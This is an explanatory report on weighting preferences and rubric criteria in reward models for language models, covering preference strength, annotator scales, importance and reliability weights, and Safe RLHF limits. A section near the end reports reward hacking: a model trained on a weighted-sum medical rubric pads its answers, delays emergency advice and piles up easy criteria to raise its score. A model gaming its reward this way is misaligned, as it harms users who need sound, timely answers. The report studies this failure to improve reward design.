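Strength of preference helped when the team used it as a multiplier. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. The team multiplied this penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose that in one kind of pair, half the annotators call the accurate response much better and the other half call the readable response slightly better. Ordinary training gives the two responses equal scores. With the multiplier, choices of the accurate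 response get three times the weight, so it scores higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

Using preference strength to set the required gap between two responses' rewards left the overall RewardBench score unchanged, but only because a rise in safety from 90.5 to 94.6 offset a fall in reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. RewardBench weights its four categories equally. A developer who cared more about safety than reasoning would consider the change an improvement, but one with the opposite priorities would not.

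The multiplier also makes "much better" count exactly three times as much as "slightly better", but real differences can be far larger, judging by the amounts of money that annotators named in Whitfill and Slocum's study. In one example, the rejected response was a spreadsheet error message instead of an answer. In another, both responses were accurate, but one was more formal and informative. After the researchers adjusted for how widely each annotator's amounts varied, the first improvement was worth 6.34 and the second 0.13, a ratio of nearly 50. Annotators reported that naming an amount added only about 6–10% to the time they spent on each pair. Training on the amounts improved results on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots. However, nobody had to pay, so the amounts may not match what people would actually pay.

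The halo effect can influence ratings of separate attributes, but people can evidently still see good and bad qualities in the same response. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI responses on five qualities. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic and 34% as stereotyped. A developer could reduce the remaining halo effect by having different annotators rate different attributes, but would then have to pay more people to read each response.

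### How finely to ask

A scale with more points can preserve more information. To test whether this improves training, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on toxicity ratings. The models' toxicity fell by .242 with a five-point scale, .225 with a three-point scale and .198 with a yes-or-no scale, so the reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the yes-or-no scale.

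Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that finer answers also make it easier to learn from a small group. They asked 39 people in Thailand about 1,020 social questions and used some people's answers to predict how the others would respond. With five-point answers, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a simple average to predict equally well, but it had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers.

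In both studies, however, everyone answered on the finer scale, and the researchers converted the answers to coarser scales afterwards. Ali and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings to make their yes-or-no version, which also left less data. The results show that discarding detail is wasteful, but people might answer more carefully if they had only two options from the start.

Finer scales are useful only if people use them consistently. In the experiment on personalised answers, ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

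| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Because people could also call two answers "about the same", random choices would have agreed only about 41% of the time, so even slight preferences seem to contain some information. With so few pairs, the difference between 59% and 74% could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

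A larger repeat test could help assign numerical strengths to the labels. If we ignore ties and assume that each answer is an independent draw, an agreement rate of 74% means that people pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time, and a rate of 59% means that they pick it about 71% of the time. In log odds, these are 1.7 and 0.9, so "much better" would be about twice as strong as "slightly better", not three times.

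*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained only on strong preferences, rather than keeping the slight ones at a lower weight. Wang and colleagues also removed slight preferences. They filtered out disagreement in the same way as for NVIDIA's later dataset, then dropped another 22% of pairs because their average was close to a tie. Agreement among annotators rose from .49 to .88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

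Both filters make the labels more reliable, but they may remove the pairs that are most informative about relative importance, because an analyst finds the ratio between two weights from the point at which annotators become indifferent. Without near-ties, the remaining pairs may mostly be ones that any reasonable weights would decide the same way.

### Training annotators and changing the question

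Annotators may also be inconsistent because they judge by different standards. One may choose the response that is more pleasant to read, and another the response that would be safer to act on. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether training and the wording of the question can get people to use the same standard.

Their participants compared paths that a vehicle took through a grid, where it lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. A path could be judged by the points the vehicle had collected so far or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones. The researchers taught everyone the point values, so participants could calculate which path was better by either standard.

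| Change | People in each group | Moved choices toward points collected | Moved choices toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The training for the harder calculation did not carry over to a new game. Participants in that group said they had more trouble concentrating and following the standard, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training tired them. People were also already judging the paths largely by the quality of the decisions, which left less room for improvement.

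Small changes in wording had small and sometimes unexpected effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people's choices depend slightly more on points collected. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither of two new questions significantly moved people toward its intended standard, and one significantly moved them toward the other question's intended standard.

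People who had learned to count points did so more consistently, but the reward functions that the researchers fitted to their choices still performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of counting points, which is that several different reward functions can fit the same choices.

For AI responses, a developer could replace "Which response is better?" with "Which response would you rather a friend relied on?" The grid experiments give some reason to expect an effect, but they don't show how large it would be or in which direction. They also concerned two ways of judging a sequence of moves, not the relative weights of accuracy and readability. The developer would need to test the new wording on designed pairs to see whether it gives accuracy more weight and whether it changes any other weights.

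### Time and authority

Careful checking is slow. In the main comparison by Jain and colleagues, people judged about 14 sentences an hour. At that rate, checking two ten-sentence responses would take well over an hour, so a developer could not do it for tens of thousands of pairs. The developer could instead check a random sample thoroughly and compare the results with ordinary labels for the same pairs. If ordinary annotators turn out to notice only a third of the errors, the developer learns that the labels understate the weight of accuracy, and by roughly how much, which they could not learn from the labels alone.

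Checking can't determine how much an error should matter, and the answer may depend on whom the developer asks. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's.

How developers combine ratings also matters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every individual rating, toxicity fell by .242, compared with .158 when they used the majority's view of each response. Using every rating gave the models about three times as many examples, but this probably explains little of the difference, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by .229 with no more examples than majority voting. A majority vote ignores how strongly the minority objects, so it can lower the weight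 of a harm that only some people recognise.

Developers could divide the work, as Hammond and Adelman did with the Denver bullets. People with the relevant knowledge would judge how accurate or safe each response is, and a smaller group accountable for the decision would set the weight of each quality, or make safety a minimum requirement that no other quality can offset. This arrangement fits annotators who stand in for the company or provide evidence about facts. But if annotators are meant to represent the public, training them to apply the company's weights would remove the judgment the company asked them for.

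## Tests of equal and unequal weights in reward scoring

After people or programs judge a response's accuracy, safety and readability separately, a developer must combine the judgments into one reward. With a rubric, the weights appear in a formula, so researchers can change only the weights and observe the effect. In most of these tests, a language model, called the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The tests therefore examine the formula's weights rather than how much people value each quality.

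### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the simplest version of the method, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

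Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One rubric is for a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but it is safer to start with about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Suppose response A recommends the safe dose but leaves out the steps of the calculation and the patient's test results, which are two of the important criteria. Response B recommends 400 units but meets every other criterion.

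| | A: safe dose, less detail | B: unsafe dose, full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 / 7 = .71 | 6 / 7 = .86 |
| Hand-set weights | 3.9 / 5.3 = .74 | 4.3 / 5.3 = .81 |

The hand-set weights reduce B's lead but don't reverse it. A would win only if the safe-dose criterion had more than twice the weight of an important criterion. Across the medical dataset, 31% of the criteria are essential, and the hand-set weights raise their share of the total weight to only about 42%.

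Perhaps for this reason, importance labels made little difference when Gunjal and colleagues tested them. A model trained with the labels scored 37.2% on a set of medical conversations, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the minor criteria seem to have helped.

Equal weighting is common practice, as Yang, Pan and colleagues note in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026). It spares developers from deciding which criteria matter more, and when the criteria rise and fall together, other weights would produce nearly the same ranking because of the flat maximum.

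The formula also has to handle penalties, and small differences in how it does so change how much a violation lowers the score. Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria with weights of 3 and 1 and a penalty with a weight of 2. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding the penalty, so an empty response scores 2 / 6, or .33. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for scoring with rubrics, subtracts the penalty from the credit for desirable criteria, so an empty response scores 0. With the same weights, a violation lowers the score by up to .33 under the first formula and up to .5 under the second.

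### Weighting by importance

Yang and colleagues give an example of how equal weights can fail. When someone asks for the capital of France, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing line scores higher than a bare "Paris" because it meets more criteria.

Their remedy is a version of AHP, the method from decision analysis that compares attributes two at a time. For each prompt, a language model picks the more important of two criteria, and it sees each pair in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. The weights are those that best fit all the comparisons (formally, the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios). If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons included in the input.

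Suppose the language model ranks accuracy first, tone second and layout third. With α set to 2, the weights are .49, .31 and .20. With α set to 3, they are .58, .28 and .14. The model supplies only the order, and the researchers' choice of α determines how unequal the weights are.

The team tested the method on six sets of response pairs with known winners. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts from the judge, so only the weights differed.

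| Test set | Equal weights | Numbers from a language model | Less weight for overlapping criteria | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | .771 | .778 | .780 | .795 |
| ResearchQA | .583 | .589 | .610 | .612 |
| JudgeBench | .762 | .770 | .772 | .783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | .740 | .731 | .760 | .769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | .805 | .802 | .815 | .818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | .720 | .723 | .744 | .762 |

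Importance weights from pairwise comparisons beat equal weights on all six test sets, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a language model directly for numerical weights helped much less, and did worse than equal weights on two test sets.

The method in the table's fourth column ignores importance and only gives less weight to criteria that tend to go together, yet it achieved nearly two thirds of the average gain. Part of the harm from equal weights therefore seems to come from counting the same quality several times, as with the two kinds of risk in the Denver bullet study.

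Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each test set, which could inflate their results. When they varied it on four of the sets, accuracy rose clearly once important criteria counted at least twice as much as less important ones, and changed little at higher ratios. At every ratio of 2 or more that they tried, average accuracy on the four sets was higher than with the best rival method. This fits McClelland's advice that getting the order right gives most of the benefit.

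Importance weights also helped in training. On AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots, the smallest of three models had a length-adjusted win rate of 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights, and 23.5% after training with importance weights. For the strongest of the three, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%.

These results are evidence that equal weights can be worse than unequal ones, but they don't show that the new weights are right. The importance judgments came from GPT-4.1, and Yang and colleagues warn that a language model like this may lack the knowledge to make them in fields such as healthcare. And when a test counts the response people preferred as the winner, weights that copied any excessive taste people have for neat layout would also do well.

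### Weighting by reliability

A criterion can also get less weight because the judge is often wrong about it. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers six versions of each question about a response, worded differently but with the same meaning. The verdict is probably reliable if all six answers agree, but it may not be if they split four to two.

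Pan and colleagues turned agreement into a weight using about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers they knew. For each one, they measured the gap between the share of "yes" answers and the correct answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. They then calculated each new verdict's gap as if the majority answer were correct. Its weight is roughly the share of the 2,000 known gaps that are at least as large. A unanimous verdict has a gap of 0, so its weight is 1. A four-to-two verdict has a gap of one third, so if 200 of the 2,000 known gaps were at least that large, its weight would be about 0.1. Finally, they rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

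Equal weights did worst in nearly every comparison. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, equal weights had an accuracy of .625 on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2. Two simpler ways of allowing for uncertainty reached .688 and .731, and the new method reached .759. One exception was on RM-Bench, where a method that asked the judge repeatedly with some randomness scored .711, below the .729 for equal weights.

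Some of the gain came from the six wordings themselves, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer.

| Judge | One answer, equal weights | Majority of six, equal weights | Majority of six, reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .625 | .682 | .759 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | .679 | .684 | .721 |
| GLM 5.3 | .730 | .741 | .769 |

The choice of criteria mattered far more than their weights. On RubricBench, with Qwen 3.8 Max as judge and equal weights, accuracy was .791 with rubrics that people had checked and .538 with rubrics from a language model. Reliability weights raised accuracy with the language model's rubrics only to .551. This fits Dawes's view that the main task is to choose the right variables.

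Reliability weights, unlike importance weights, can make a less important quality count for more. If the judge is unsure about accuracy and certain about layout, accuracy loses weight, as it did with the annotator who discounted unreliable impressions, and layout can then count for more even if the developer considers accuracy more important. Discounting can be a sensible way to guess which of two particular responses is better, but a model trained on the discounted scores gains more reward by improving its layout than by checking its facts.

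The danger does not seem to have materialised when Pan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on prompts about science and everyday chat. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, was 55.1% after training with equal weights and 65.7% with reliability weights. In this setting, noise from unreliable verdicts may have done more harm than the lower weight on difficult criteria.

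### ENCORE and widely spread ratings

In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed entropy as a simpler sign that a safety rule is unreliable. Their method, ENCORE, uses a language model to rate every response from 0 to 1 on each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Entropy measures how widely a rule's ratings are spread. It is 0 when all the ratings are the same and highest when every rating is equally common. Ratings on rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences. The correlation between entropy and agreement across the ten rules was −.84 in one dataset and −.96 in another.

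Each rule gets a weight proportional to

e^(−entropy / 2)

A rule with an entropy of 1 therefore has about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2, so the weights are only moderately unequal. On the safety questions in RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. In the other four, accuracy changed by two percentage points or less.

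ENCORE weights rules by their reliability rather than their importance, and entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability. A perfect rater's scores will be more spread out if half the responses in a dataset break a rule (entropy .69) than if only 1% do (entropy .06). Li and colleagues also prove that a rule will get almost no weight in ordinary Bradley–Terry training if its scores don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. But correct ratings can also be widely spread, so the proof doesn't justify penalising spread in general.

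A useful side effect of this flaw is that ENCORE, unlike a regression on ordinary feedback, tends to give a high weight to a rule that responses rarely break, as long as the rater applies it consistently.

### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

A weight in the formula is not the same as influence on the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. They define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score for responses that meet it and its average score for responses that don't. Then

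influence = weight × reward gain

Suppose the judge is rarely sure whether a response is accurate, so it gives accurate responses an average accuracy score of .7 and inaccurate ones .5. For headings, it gives .95 when they are present and .05 when they are absent. Being accurate then raises the accuracy score by .2, and including headings raises the headings score by .9. Even if accuracy has a weight of 3 and headings a weight of 1, accuracy adds .6 to the total reward and headings add .9.

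The imbalance was large in practice. For one judge, Mistral-7B, a criterion one standard deviation above the average had about 2.5 times the gain of a criterion one standard deviation below it.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion had the same gain, but this made the rankings worse, even though they had the correct answers. The share of response groups that the judge ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling magnifies the judge's errors along with its signal. In the example, if scores for both criteria vary at random by .2 around their averages, dividing by the gains increases that variation to 1.0 for accuracy and .22 for headings.

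To see when unequal gains do harm, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

difference in reward = difference in criteria met + effect of unequal gains + judge's errors

The first part is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The second part favours the better response if the criteria that only it meets have large gains, and favours the worse response if that response meets the large-gain criteria instead. Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

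Fan and colleagues then cut off very high and very low scores to limit how much any one criterion could contribute. This raised the share of exact rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.9% with the same formula.

### The test of official weights

The same study compared equal weights with the dataset's "official" weights, which represent each criterion's importance. It also tried weights that a small network had learned from examples. Two judges and five ways of transforming the scores gave ten comparisons.

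| Compared with equal weights | Exact rankings rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official importance weights | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Learned weights | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The changes from official weights were small. Judging from the percentages, there were about 520 groups of responses, so the largest fall, just under one percentage point, amounted to five groups and the largest rise to nine.

This only appears to contradict Yang and colleagues' results, because Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by counting how many criteria each response meets. Suppose one response meets only the criterion for accuracy, with an official weight of 3, and another meets two criteria about style, with weights of 1 each. The official weights rank the accurate response first by 3 to 2, but Fan and colleagues count this as an error because the other response meets more criteria. Equal weights are correct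 by definition, apart from the judge's mistakes and unequal gains, so the test can't show whether important criteria should count for more.

A weight may not have its intended effect. If the judge barely distinguishes accurate from inaccurate responses, tripling accuracy's weight may still leave it with less influence than layout. The learned weights probably did better because the network adjusted for how the judge scored each criterion. That makes them closer to reliability weights than to importance weights. The network also learned them from rankings that counted every criterion equally.

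### When no weights are good enough

In the bicarbonate example, a higher weight on the safe dose could have put the right response first. But a longer rubric would have more minor criteria that could offset an unsafe dose, so the weight would have to rise again. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used such a sum to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. They measured coverage, which is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

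| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

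Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. In another response, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call an ambulance.

The researchers had found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the total reward as a correct decision about an emergency and is much easier to produce, so a model that maximises that total learns to add reminders.

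Grouping changes this incentive. Suppose the reminder and the emergency decision are in the same group, and the model gets the decision right 10% of the time. Under a sum, the model always gets credit for the reminder, but with grouping it gets that credit only in the 10% of cases where the decision is also right.

Grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and every trained version in the table was still far below the untrained model. The single overall score did as well as the groups, so strict requirements may not explain the improvement. Under both methods, no criterion earns credit entirely by itself. The effect also depends on the task, since training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing. A language model, rather than doctors, judged all the responses.

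*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also objects that a plain sum ignores how criteria depend on one another. For instance, a response with the wrong diagnosis should not earn credit for explaining a treatment well.

### Safe RLHF and thresholds

The idea of taking safety out of the sum is older than these rubrics. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. No annotator has to decide how much help makes up for how much harm. The developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the aim is then to

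maximise average helpfulness, with average harm no higher than a limit d

In practice, the training maximises average helpfulness − λ × (average harm − d). The weight on harm, λ, changes during training rather than staying fixed. The training raises it while average harm is above the limit d and lowers it when average harm is below d.

Suppose a developer can choose between three models and sets the limit on average harm at 1.

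| Model | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − 2 × harm | Helpfulness − 3 × harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Y | 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Z | 3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Yes |

The limit rules out X, and Y is more helpful than Z. If harm counts double, X has the highest sum. If the developer then counts harm triple, Z has the highest sum, even though it is the least helpful model. Y never has the highest sum, because X leads for any weight on harm up to about 2.6 and Z leads for any weight above that.

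A limit on average harm also has a weakness. A model that gave X's responses 34% of the time and Z's the rest of the time would average .98 for harm and 5.04 for helpfulness. It would meet the limit and be slightly more helpful than Y, even though about a third of its responses came from X, which is far over the limit.

Later methods have tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. A third, SafeDPO, pursues the same goal with ordinary supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model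 unchanged and applies the trade-off as it writes its response.

A developer can also apply a limit to each response. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, positive criteria earn weighted partial credit, but a confirmed violation of a pitfall criterion cancels that credit. With a rule like this for unsafe doses, response B in the bicarbonate example would score 0 and response A would keep its .74.

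Such a veto still depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge notices B's unsafe dose only one time in three. B averages .67, scoring 0 when the judge notices and 1 when it does not, so A remains ahead. Under the hand-set weights without a veto, B would average .94. But if the judge also mistakes a safe dose for an unsafe one 10% of the time, the veto lowers A's average to .66, and B is narrowly ahead again.
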